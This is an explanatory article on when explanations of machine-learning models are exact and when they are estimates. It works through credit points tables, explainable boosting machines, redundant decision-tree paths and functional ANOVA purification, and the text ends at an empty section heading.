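# Glass-box models and post-hoc explanations: when an explanation is exact and when it is an estimate

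## What glass-box models and post-hoc explanations are

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate risks, such as the risk that a borrower will stop paying or that a breast lesion is malignant. People affected by these estimates often want to know where they came from. A glass-box model is simple enough that a reader can see this in the model's own parts. A black-box model has too many parts, or parts too entangled, for anyone to read this way, so someone has to apply a separate method to the finished model to infer which inputs mattered. The result is a post-hoc explanation, from the Latin for "after this".

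A refused loan shows the difference. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released records of 10,459 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 facts about each applicant and a note of whether the applicant fell more than 90 days behind within two years. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, fitted a points table to these records, in the style that banks have long used. Every applicant starts at 385 points, and sixteen variables then add or subtract. Here are three of them, without their middle bands:

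| Variable | Worst band | Points | Best band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | up to 67.1 | −11 | above 81.3 | +14 |
| Average months in file | up to 59.3 | −13 | above 80.4 | +8 |
| Revolving credit in use, % | above 59.4 | −13 | up to 26.3 | +8 |

Suppose an applicant falls in the worst band on all three and the other thirteen variables cancel out. The score is 385 − 11 − 13 − 13 = 348. On this table's scale, 500 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 that the applicant repays, and every 20 points double the odds. A score of 348 lies 7.6 halvings below 500, which leaves odds of about 0.26 to 1, or a risk of serious arrears near 80%. If the lender refuses, that subtraction is the explanation, and it is also the calculation that produced the refusal. The applicant can see, too, that paying down card balances to the best band would bring back 21 points and slightly more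 than double the odds. (The odds by the table's reckoning, that is. Whether the applicant would become a safer borrower is another matter.)

Bücker and colleagues also fitted a gradient-boosting model to the same records. It adds up the outputs of 10,000 small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no tests, which is too many for anyone to work out by reading them why an applicant was refused. To explain a single prediction, they used iBreakDown, which brings in the applicant's features one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. It shows these movements as a bar chart, with the most influential features first. The bars add up to the model's output, much as the points do. But their lengths depend on the order in which the features came in, so the team also averaged over several orders. Order doesn't matter in the points table, where heavy use of revolving credit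 always loses an applicant 13 points.

### The basic terms

A feature is one input to a model, such as the average age of an applicant's accounts. The model is the fitted rule that turns features into a number. The score is that number before it is converted into a probability or a decision. A contribution is the part of the score that an explanation assigns to one feature for one person.

An additive model computes its score as a constant plus one function per feature. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the usual form is

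log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*₀ + *s*₁(*x*₁) + *s*₂(*x*₂) + … + *s*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

The left-hand side is the log-odds. Modellers add on this scale because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while log-odds can rise or fall without limit. Each *s* on the right is a shape function, which is the same for every applicant. The credit table is an additive model whose shape functions are step functions, with one step per band. One point in the table corresponds to a change of about 0.035 in the log-odds. Some additive models also include functions of pairs of features.

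*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a user if the user, starting from the same inputs in familiar terms, arrives at the same outputs. The additive form makes this much easier to check. A model with a hundred yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. If the model is additive, 101 numbers (one per feature plus a constant) determine its output for every input.

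Glass-box models include additive models, short decision trees and brief lists of if-then rules. Other writers call such models white-box, intrinsically interpretable or inherently interpretable.

"Black box" also commonly refers to a function that a company keeps secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for these and for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend. Publishing a function ends the secrecy but doesn't make the function simpler, so it would let people understand a secret points table but would help little with 10,000 trees.

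Because credit-score formulas are secret, customers get post-hoc explanations even where the formula may be simple. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe a person who receives two notices about one credit score. One praises the customer for using little credit, and the other warns that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Both could be true of the formula, but the customer cannot tell whether to open more accounts and borrow more, because neither notice says how much each factor affects the score.

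### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the model's general behaviour. For a points table, the full table is the global explanation, and the rows that apply to one person are the local one.

Explaining a black box overall and explaining one of its predictions require separate work. To rank features globally, Bücker and colleagues shuffled one column of the data at a time and measured how much worse the model then predicted. An auditor can use that ranking to see what the model relies on overall, but it may not apply to any given applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters a great deal globally may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa.

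An explanation of the model in general is a poor substitute for an explanation of one refusal, because features can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of others. One can check for this by varying a single feature for several applicants and plotting how each prediction changes. If the model is additive, the curves are parallel on the score scale, so the average curve has the right shape for every applicant. If features interact, the curves can diverge or cross, and the average may not describe any actual applicant. Bücker and colleagues read European data protection law as requiring banks to be able to give both kinds of explanation.

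### Three questions about any explanation

Discussions of "interpretability" often confuse three questions: whether the explanation describes the model correctly, whether a person can follow it, and whether the model is right about the world. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates them as descriptive accuracy, relevancy (insight for a particular audience) and predictive accuracy. These terms match the questions closely but not perfectly, as the last question will show.

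The contributions in the credit table describe the model correctly because they are the arithmetic it performs. A post-hoc explanation has to be checked, because it can reproduce the model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race and predict well even if the original never does. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Outsiders cannot inspect the formula to find out, because it is secret.

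The label "inherently interpretable" needs checking too. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. The weights seem to explain which words mattered, but several research groups tested whether they do and reached contradictory conclusions.

Whether a person can follow an explanation depends on the person and on the size of the model. CHADS₂, a score that doctors use to estimate stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat, is a very small model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes it as giving two points for a past stroke and one each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. A doctor can memorize the whole model. A linear model with several thousand features has the same form, and every weight is open to inspection,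 but there are too many for anyone to understand why it gave a particular answer.

Glass-box and black-box models differ by degree. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that a high-dimensional linear model or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton distinguishes two tests: whether a person can work through the entire model by hand, and whether they can make sense of each part. A large tree can pass the first test for a single prediction but fail it for the whole model, since following one applicant from root to leaf may take a dozen steps while the full tree has thousands of nodes. Researchers who want trees to count as readable therefore cap their size, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does by limiting depth.

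Understanding each part also requires meaningful inputs. The credit table only partly meets this requirement, because one of its variables, the "external risk estimate", is itself a judgement of risk from elsewhere. The table shows exactly how many points that estimate contributes to an applicant's score, but not how anyone arrived at it.

A clear explanation most easily obscures the remaining question, whether the model is right about the world. Bücker and colleagues describe how loan records can mislead. Banks tend to add a second debtor when the first applicant looks weak, so in past data loans with two debtors may default more often. A model fitted to such data will raise an applicant's score when the second debtor is removed. A points table would show this effect exactly, but a lender who acted on it would make loans riskier.

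Lipton retells a medical case of the same kind, in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. The model could thus have high "predictive accuracy" in the ordinary sense, accuracy on held-out records, and still give dangerous advice. Lipton also notes that the weight on flu vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy, though either weight would describe its own model exactly.

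An explanation is exact when the contributions it lists are the quantities the model adds up. It may still be too long to follow, and the model may still be wrong. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models can produce distrust as easily as trust, and that they give users the means to decide whether to trust a model. For example, a loan officer who sees points awarded for removing a second debtor can object to that part of the model.

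### How the dispute arose

Liu and colleagues trace points tables back about a century, to the sociologist Ernest Burgess's scores of 0 to 21 for predicting success on parole. Experts often built such tables without data or by rounding regression coefficients to whole numbers.

The flexible version came from statistics. In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) replaced the straight-line terms of standard regression with smooth curves that an algorithm estimates from the data, which gives the formula above. They wanted analysts to be able to find curved effects, such as a risk that rises and then levels off, without guessing the shape beforehand. Explaining a machine's decision to the person it concerns became a goal only later.

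In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which explains one prediction of any classifier by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. In one of their demonstrations, a text classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME indicated that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which could not be seen from its accuracy. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

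A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Their paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, acknowledges that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For complex models, they proposed a simpler stand-in and proved that only one way of dividing the credit meets three conditions they thought reasonable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a prior choice of what value to assign to the model when only some of the features are known.

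In a 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called on people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. Rudin argued that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful and that the supposed loss of accuracy from using a glass box is often a myth. The following year, Bücker and colleagues were more favorable to post-hoc methods, arguing that they can bring a complex credit model to a comparable degree of interpretability.

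The two camps are partly discussing different situations. Rudin addresses people who have yet to choose a model. Madsen and colleagues also consider cases such as a court that must find out why an existing model caused harm, where advice to have built a different model doesn't help. Rudin has kept the same position on lending, where the choice is usually still open. In an August 2026 interview with Scallan, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin named loan decisions among the problems where the data are too noisy to support a complicated model.

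## Reading the exact explanation of a glass-box model

Anyone who has a fitted additive model can explain one of its outputs by redoing the calculation. For outcomes of any kind, the additive formula becomes

g(E[*y* | *x*]) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here the *f*s are the shape functions, *b*₀ is the constant, and E[*y* | *x*] is the model's expected outcome given features *x*. The new term, g, is the link function, which converts the expected outcome to a scale where contributions add. For yes-or-no outcomes, the expected outcome is a probability and g is usually the log-odds, as before. For a quantity such as a house price, g usually leaves the value unchanged, so the contributions are in the same units as the price.

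We can explain one person's result by looking up each shape function at that person's value, adding the results to the constant, and undoing g. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe this procedure in *InterpretML* for a software package of the same name. They say the sum passes through the link function, but they mean its inverse, which turns a log-odds total *s* into the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

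Here is the calculation for one patient in an invented model of heart-attack risk:

| Line | Patient's value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Blood pressure | 150 | +0.5 |
| Age | 68 | +0.8 |
| Total | | −0.7 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e⁰·⁷), or 0.33. These lines are the whole explanation because they include everything the model did for this patient.

The patient will probably ask how many percentage points of that 33% come from age, but there is no single answer. The constant alone gives a risk of 12%. Adding age first raises it to 23%, and adding blood pressure then raises it to 33%. In the other order, blood pressure raises it to 18%, and age then raises it to 33%.

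| Contribution | Worth if added first | Worth if added last |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, +0.5 | 6 points | 10 points |
| Age, +0.8 | 11 points | 15 points |

Both orders give the same 21-point total, but they divide it differently because the curve from log-odds to probability is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. For a patient at −5.0, the same +0.8 would raise the risk from 0.7% to 1.5%, which is less than one point. But +0.8 multiplies the odds by about 2.2 in any order and for any patient.

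### How an EBM becomes a set of tables

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) has the same additive form as a points table, but it might look like a black box because it fits its shape functions with many small decision trees.

The algorithm fits the model in rounds, working through the features one at a time. It takes one feature, say age, and fits a shallow tree that may split only on age to the remaining error in the current predictions. It then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age function and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds and a learning rate of 0.01, which means that each tree's output is multiplied by 0.01 before it is added. The small steps matter when features are correlated. If the algorithm started with age and took large steps, it could attribute to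 age an effect that belongs partly to blood pressure. When it takes tiny steps and rotates through the features, their order stops mattering. The software also repeats the fitting on many random subsamples of the data and averages the resulting functions. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) explains that this makes the functions more stable.

A model can use millions of trees per feature, but nobody has to read them, because trees that split on the same single feature can be merged into one table. Suppose one tree adds −0.02 below age 50 and +0.01 from 50 up, while another adds −0.01 below 65 and +0.03 from 65 up. Together they make a table with three rows: −0.03 below 50, 0.00 from 50 to 64, and +0.04 from 65 up. A third tree that splits at 50 or 65 changes the entries without adding a row. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang,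 Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that a feature with *N* distinct split points needs a table of *N* + 1 values, however many trees there are. Replacing the trees with their tables doesn't change any prediction, so the explanation is exact.

The same argument applies to ordinary boosted trees, provided they are shallow. If each tree tests at most two features, the trees can be merged into a table for each feature and a grid for each pair. With three features per tree, the grids become three-dimensional. Yang and colleagues go no further than three, and say that with four or more, separating out the interactions becomes difficult and sometimes impossible. So whether a person can read a boosted model depends far more on how many features each tree combines than on how many trees there are.

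### Pairs of features

An EBM fits the one-feature functions first and then adds functions for selected pairs of features. The sum is still exact, but the explanation gains a line such as "age and blood pressure together: +0.1". Yang and colleagues give half of this amount to each feature, which is a reasonable convention, but the model contains no such split, so an exact explanation should list the pair separately. Even then, the number on the pair's line is partly arbitrary until someone decides how much of the joint effect the one-feature functions should hold.

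Pairs also make the model as a whole harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour of day is spread over one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces. The paper proposes giving a feature several curves where needed, with simple conditions that determine which one applies. The hour gets one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off, with a single broad peak around midday. Each prediction again has one contribution per feature. In a test, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps of pairs.

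### Neural additive models, and how jagged a curve should be

A neural additive model replaces the trees with one small neural network per feature. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) introduced this model, which trains the networks together and adds up their outputs. No one can understand a network with three hidden layers by reading its weights, but each network takes one number and returns one number, so a graph of its output against its input shows everything it does. Agarwal and colleagues call these graphs "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, which is true for a model without pair terms.

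An exact graph can still be hard to make sense of. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the pair functions of EBMs and similar models have such irregular contours that a practitioner cannot check them against what is known in the field. Koike's alternative uses a few functions of feature pairs, each with the shape of a single smooth hill or valley. For one *Titanic* passenger, the constant is −0.010 and three components contribute +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097. Koike gives the total as −1.919, or a 13% chance of survival. (The printed numbers add up to −1.920. A gap in the last digit is rounding, but a larger one would mean that a line was missing.)

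Agarwal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of irregular curves. They designed a new network unit that lets their functions jump, because real data do. In their model of Californian house prices, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, which a smooth curve would hide. Both views have merit, so a reader needs a way to tell a real jump from noise. Agarwal and colleagues draw the curves from several separately trained models on one graph and shade the background by the amount of data. If a jump appears in all the curves where data are plentiful, it is worth asking an expert in the field to explain it. Where data are sparse, the curves tend to scatter, and a jump may mean very little.

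### Points tables

A sparse scoring system is an additive model in which most features have no effect and the rest contribute small whole numbers of points. On the CHADS₂ stroke score, a 78-year-old with hypertension and a past stroke gets 1 point for age, 1 for hypertension and 2 for the stroke, for a total of 4. This breakdown explains the score exactly, but a separate table or formula has to convert the score into a risk.

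Rounding a model's coefficients to whole numbers changes its predictions slightly. Suppose a hospital wants the heart-attack model on a card and lets one point stand for 0.25 in log-odds. The constant becomes −8, blood pressure +2, and age +3, rounded from +3.2. The total is −3 points, or −0.75 in log-odds, which puts the patient's risk at 32% instead of the original 33%. "Three points for age" explains the 32% exactly but the 33% only approximately, so a hospital that explains decisions with the card should also use the card to make them.

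### Tree paths and needless conditions

The explanation of a decision tree's prediction is the path from the root to a leaf, which is a list of conditions the person met rather than a sum of contributions. The path is exact in the sense that everyone who meets all its conditions gets the same prediction. But it can include conditions that are unnecessary for the prediction.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment (*x*₁ = 1) or exceeded a credit limit (*x*₂ = 1). A decision tree for this rule might test for missed payments first, and test the credit limit only if there are none. For an applicant at (0, 1), the path through the tree gives the explanation "refused because you have never missed a payment and have exceeded your limit". Both facts are true and together guarantee a refusal, but exceeding the limit is enough by itself. The wording makes a clean payment record sound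 like a reason for refusal. A scoring system for the same rule, with one point per fault and refusal at one point or more, would give the clean payment record zero points.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) use the same "*x*₁ or *x*₂" tree in *On Explaining Decision Trees*. They call a path redundant if you can drop at least one of its conditions and the rest still guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. To find out how common redundant paths are, they trained trees on 80 public datasets with Interpretable AI, a commercial tool meant to produce readable trees, and with ITI. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of six, while ITI grew deeper ones.

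| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average over datasets | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that those paths cover, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Redundant paths, "lending" dataset | 73% | 69% |
| Redundant paths, "letter" dataset | 1% | 6% |

On the redundant paths in the lending trees, about a quarter of the conditions were unnecessary. The results vary greatly between datasets, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular tree. The second row counts possible combinations of feature values, many of which may never occur, so it doesn't measure the share of real applicants who would receive an explanation with unnecessary conditions.

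The same group extended the work in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). This paper reports identical averages for 67 datasets, but its table for ITI repeats the rows for the other program, so the 2020 paper is the one to consult for individual datasets. The new evidence concerns "optimal sparse" trees, which researchers had designed to be as small as possible for their accuracy. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in these were redundant. That is a striking range, though it comes from four published trees with five to nine paths each. One of them predicts the outcome of noughts and crosses from five squares of the board. A path in it tests all five, although two of the conditions, an X at top right and an X at bottom right, settle the tree's prediction. Deep trees can be much worse. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path runs through 40 tests where five or six features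 are enough. (Some of those tests may revisit the same feature.)

Better training would not remove the problem. Izza and colleagues prove this for the rule "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or … or *x*ₘ". Whichever feature a tree tests first, a 1 makes the answer "yes", and a 0 leaves the same rule with one feature fewer. The tree therefore needs a path that tests all *m* features, so its longest path to a "yes" has *m* conditions although one is enough. In the lender's tree, testing credit limits first would remove the unnecessary condition from the explanation for the applicant at (0, 1), but add one to the explanation for an applicant at (1, 0).

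The needless conditions are easy to remove afterwards. An algorithm tests the conditions on the path one at a time, letting the condition's feature take any value and checking whether the person could then reach a leaf with a different prediction. If not, it drops the condition and leaves that feature free. In the lender's tree, the only path to approval requires no missed payments and no exceeded limit. When the payment record is freed, the exceeded limit still blocks approval, so the algorithm drops the payment condition. Also freeing the credit limit would make approval possible, so it keeps that condition. On average, this took 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI, compared with 70 seconds to train a tree, and 0.29 seconds per tree for ITI.

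There may be more than one shortened explanation. For a ten-test path in one of the trees, Izza and colleagues found 39 different minimal sets of two to four features, each sufficient by itself. The set a person receives depends on the order in which the program tries to drop conditions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that removing redundant conditions from if-then rules in a different order can likewise produce a different set of rules. The phrase "whatever values the other features take" also implicitly treats features as independent, as *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) points out. A program that follows the definition literally may therefore keep a condition only to rule out an impossible combination, such as a pregnant man.

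Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if "interpretable" means having short explanations. That seems too strong for trees in general, since it rests on one meaning of the word, and their own method fixes most of the problem in a fraction of a second. The full path remains a correct record of what the tree tested, but the shortened version is clearly better for an applicant who wants to know what the refusal depended on.

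### Where the reading goes wrong

The most common mistake with an additive model is reporting contributions on the wrong scale. An age contribution of +0.8 is in log-odds, so it multiplies the odds by 2.2. It does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, and it does not make a heart attack 2.2 times as likely. In the worked example, age raises the probability by a factor of 1.9 if it is added first and 1.8 if it is added last. Even specialists label graphs of these contributions loosely. Agarwal and colleagues plot shape functions for intensive-care patients on an axis marked "mortality risk" that runs from −6 to 2, which only makes sense as log-odds. Someone who has to give percentage points can avoid confusion by stating both probabilities, as in "33% with the age contribution, 18% without it".

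Another mistake is to leave out the constant. A bar chart that shows only +0.5 for blood pressure and +0.8 for age makes the patient look in serious danger. The constant of −2.0 is larger in magnitude than the two combined, and readers can't calculate the 33% without it.

The meaning of each contribution also depends on the constant. If we subtract 1.0 from the constant and add 1.0 everywhere in the age function, every prediction stays the same, but this patient's age contributes +1.8 instead of +0.8. To prevent such shifts, Agarwal and colleagues centre each shape function so that its average over the training data is zero. A contribution of +0.8 then means 0.8 above the average for the people in those data. If the hospital centred the functions again on an older population, where age contributes +0.6 on average, this patient's age would contribute +0.2 and the constant would rise to −1.4.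 The explanation should therefore specify which population was used for centring. It should also not describe the constant as the average risk. If half the patients have log-odds of −4 and half have 0, their average log-odds are −2, which converts to a risk of 12%, but their average risk is 26%.

The last problem is that the inputs themselves can be hard to understand, like the credit table's "external risk estimate". Some preprocessing is harmless. If a program has rescaled age into standard deviations from the mean, it can convert the number back into years before anyone sees it. But if a neural network has compressed thirty measurements into five new ones, a patient can't learn anything from the curve for "component 3", even if the curve itself is clear.

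An unreadable part can also enter the sum directly. To help an EBM learn from few labelled examples, Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, and used its compressed data to compute a starting score for each person. The EBM then fitted its functions on top of these scores. Every shape function can still be inspected, but the total now includes each person's starting score, which comes from a neural network. Listing that score would keep the explanation exact, though a reader would still not know where it came from. If it were left out, the listed contributions would no longer add up to the prediction.

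## Checking whether a different explanation would fit equally well

Two analysts can explain the same prediction of the same model, both get the arithmetic right, and still disagree about which features mattered, because a function can often be written as a sum in more than one way. Another team might also have fitted an equally accurate model to the same records but got different contributions. The same team would have got somewhat different curves from a fresh set of records. None of this is visible in the explanation itself, so anyone who relies on one has to check for these alternatives.

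### One function, several sums

Suppose a hospital alarm has a score of 1 if a patient has both a fever (*x*₁ = 1) and low blood pressure (*x*₂ = 1), and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function AND. An additive model with a pair term can represent it in many ways. Here are three, with the contributions for a patient who has both signs:

| Formula | Fever | Low blood pressure | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
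| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ − OR | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ − ½XOR | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |

OR is 1 for a patient with at least one of the signs, and XOR is 1 for a patient with exactly one. The three formulas agree for every other patient too, so they are the same model. But a doctor who saw only the first row would conclude that the signs matter only in combination, and one who saw only the second would think that each sign is alarming alone and that their combination partly offsets this. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses tables like these to argue that nobody should interpret a pair term before choosing which version to use.

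Different explanations can fit an ordinary regression equally well, too. The formula *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ has a separate effect for each feature and one for their product. Measuring each feature from −1 instead of 0 lets us write the same formula as (*x*₁ + 1)(*x*₂ + 1) − 1, which has only a product and a constant.

A model without pair terms is less open to alternative explanations. If every combination of feature values can occur, we can change one feature while holding the others fixed, and any change in the output must come from that feature's function. The functions are therefore unique except for constants that can be moved from one function to another, and centring the functions fixes those constants.

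### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues propose a rule for models with pairs: a pair term may hold only what no sum of one-feature functions can reproduce. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the statistical technique "analysis of variance". It requires every row and column of a pair's table to average zero over a chosen population. If *w*(*x*₁, *x*₂) is the share of the population with a given combination of values, then

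Σ *w*(*x*₁, *x*₂) *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 0

has to hold when we fix any value of *x*₁ and sum over *x*₂, and also when we fix any value of *x*₂ and sum over *x*₁. Each one-feature function must average zero over the same population.

An algorithm can bring any model built from tables into this form by moving averages from complicated terms to simpler ones. Let's say the alarm is on a ward where 90% of patients have a fever and 50% have low blood pressure, independently of each other. We start with the whole function in the pair's table:

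| Step | Constant | Fever: no, yes | Low pressure: no, yes | Pair: neither, pressure only, fever only, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Move the average for each value of fever | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5 |
| Move the average for each value of pressure | 0 | 0, 0.5 | −0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, −0.45, −0.05, 0.05 |
| Move each function's average to the constant | 0.45 | −0.45, 0.05 | −0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, −0.45, −0.05, 0.05 |

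In the first move, the pair's table has an average value of 0.5 for patients with a fever, because half of them have low pressure. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from both fever cells and adds it to the fever function. No prediction changes at any step.

One round is enough here because the two signs are independent. If they were correlated, subtracting the column averages would disturb the row averages, and the algorithm would need another round. In simulations, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first round moves nearly everything. They also state a theorem that the remainder at least halves with each round, but that is too optimistic for strongly correlated features. If two yes-or-no features agree in 99% of cases, the remainder can shrink by as little as 2% per round, so a program should stop when the averages are close to zero rather than after a fixed number of rounds. *Using Model-Based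 Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) avoids the rounds by fitting a model without pairs to the outputs of the pair term, subtracting that model from the pair term, and adding its curves to the one-feature functions.

Purification gives a single answer for a given population, but a different population gives a different answer. Compare the ward above with one where each sign occurs in half the patients:

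| Contribution for a patient with both signs | Fever in 50%, low pressure in 50% | Fever in 90%, low pressure in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fever | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Pair | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Both columns are exact, and the alarm works the same way on both wards. Where nearly everyone has a fever, fever barely distinguishes patients, so low blood pressure gets most of the credit. A Shapley value would also divide the pair's line between the two signs. Anyone reporting purified contributions therefore has to name the population used to calculate them, as with centred curves.

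Lengerich and colleagues think the right choice is the population the data came from. This is sensible, but nobody knows that population's distribution exactly, and a table for two features can have many cells with few or no people in them. They try three estimates: equal weight for every cell, the shares in the training data, and a mixture of the two. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that gives the decomposition directly for features with a limited number of categories, even when the features depend on one another. An ordinary computer can solve it in full for up to about 10,000 combinations of values.

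They also point out that the answer is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of inputs can occur. If fever and low blood pressure always occurred together, the alarm would go off for the same people whether it depended on one sign or the other, so we could attribute the whole effect to either. Ferrere and colleagues recommend preferring the simplest decomposition, but these two are equally simple.

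### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues purified models fitted to three well-known datasets. One set of models imitated the COMPAS risk scores. In that set, many one-feature effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in other additive models, so an auditor reading the unpurified trees could have reported that a characteristic lowers the risk score when it actually raises it. Purifying the trees' pair terms brought the models much closer together, but the strength of the effects still varied considerably with the choice of population.

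In a model of Californian house prices, the raw pair term for latitude and longitude placed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. This peak came from the separate influence of the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, and it disappeared after purification.

The third dataset covers deaths in intensive care. An EBM fits its one-feature functions before its pairs, so purification should have little to move, and the age curve barely changed. But the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many of the pairs, changed a lot, and its shape near a value of 50 depended on the population. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the pair terms.

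According to *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025), EBM training now includes purification. Anyone using an older EBM or another kind of boosted-tree model should check whether it has been purified before quoting the contribution of a pair of features.

Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output. The product *x*₁*x*₂ has an interaction, but its logarithm, log *x*₁ + log *x*₂, does not. So a statement such as "age and blood pressure reinforce each other" can be true of a model's predicted probability but false of its log-odds, and anyone making it should state the scale.

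### Models that fit equally well

Purification finds one standard form for one model, but it can't rule out that a different model would have predicted just as well. The Rashomon set is the set of all such models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it for additive models as all those whose loss is at most a threshold θ. The loss combines prediction error with small penalties for complexity. In most of the paper's experiments, θ is 1% above the lowest loss found.

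Correlated features are one reason the set of models that fit equally well can be large. Suppose that everyone in the heart-attack data left school at 18, and that the model includes both age and years since leaving school. It might give a 68-year-old +0.8 for age and nothing for years since leaving school. A second model could give +0.4 for each, and a third could give +2.0 for age and −1.2 for years since leaving school. All three make the same predictions for everyone in the data. Their predictions would differ for someone who left school at 30, but the data has no such person to test them on.

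Concurvity occurs when some set of one-feature functions, not all constant, adds up to a constant for everyone in the data. One can then add those functions to a model and subtract the constant without changing its fit. In practice the sum is usually only close to constant, but that is still enough to make the curves unstable. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained a neural additive model on Californian house prices 60 times, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, stayed much the same. The importance of strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, varied far more from run to run. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, so a homeowner could have received a large positive contribution from one and a large negative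 contribution from the other.

Features can be uncorrelated even when a different explanation would fit equally well. Siems and colleagues give the example of a quantity *z*, distributed symmetrically around zero, and its size |*z*|. Their correlation is zero, but the model's curve for *z* can turn it into |*z*|. Computing the correlations between the curves' outputs is a better check.

They also propose adding a penalty for these correlations during training. On the house prices, the penalty made the curves less correlated but raised the typical error from 0.58 to 0.64. I would not take these curves as the true ones, though.

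The importances of correlated features split into two clusters because the penalty favoured one feature of a pair in some runs and its partner in others. Each model became easier to read, but which of the two features it favoured still depended largely on chance in the starting weights.

### Four accurate methods, different stories

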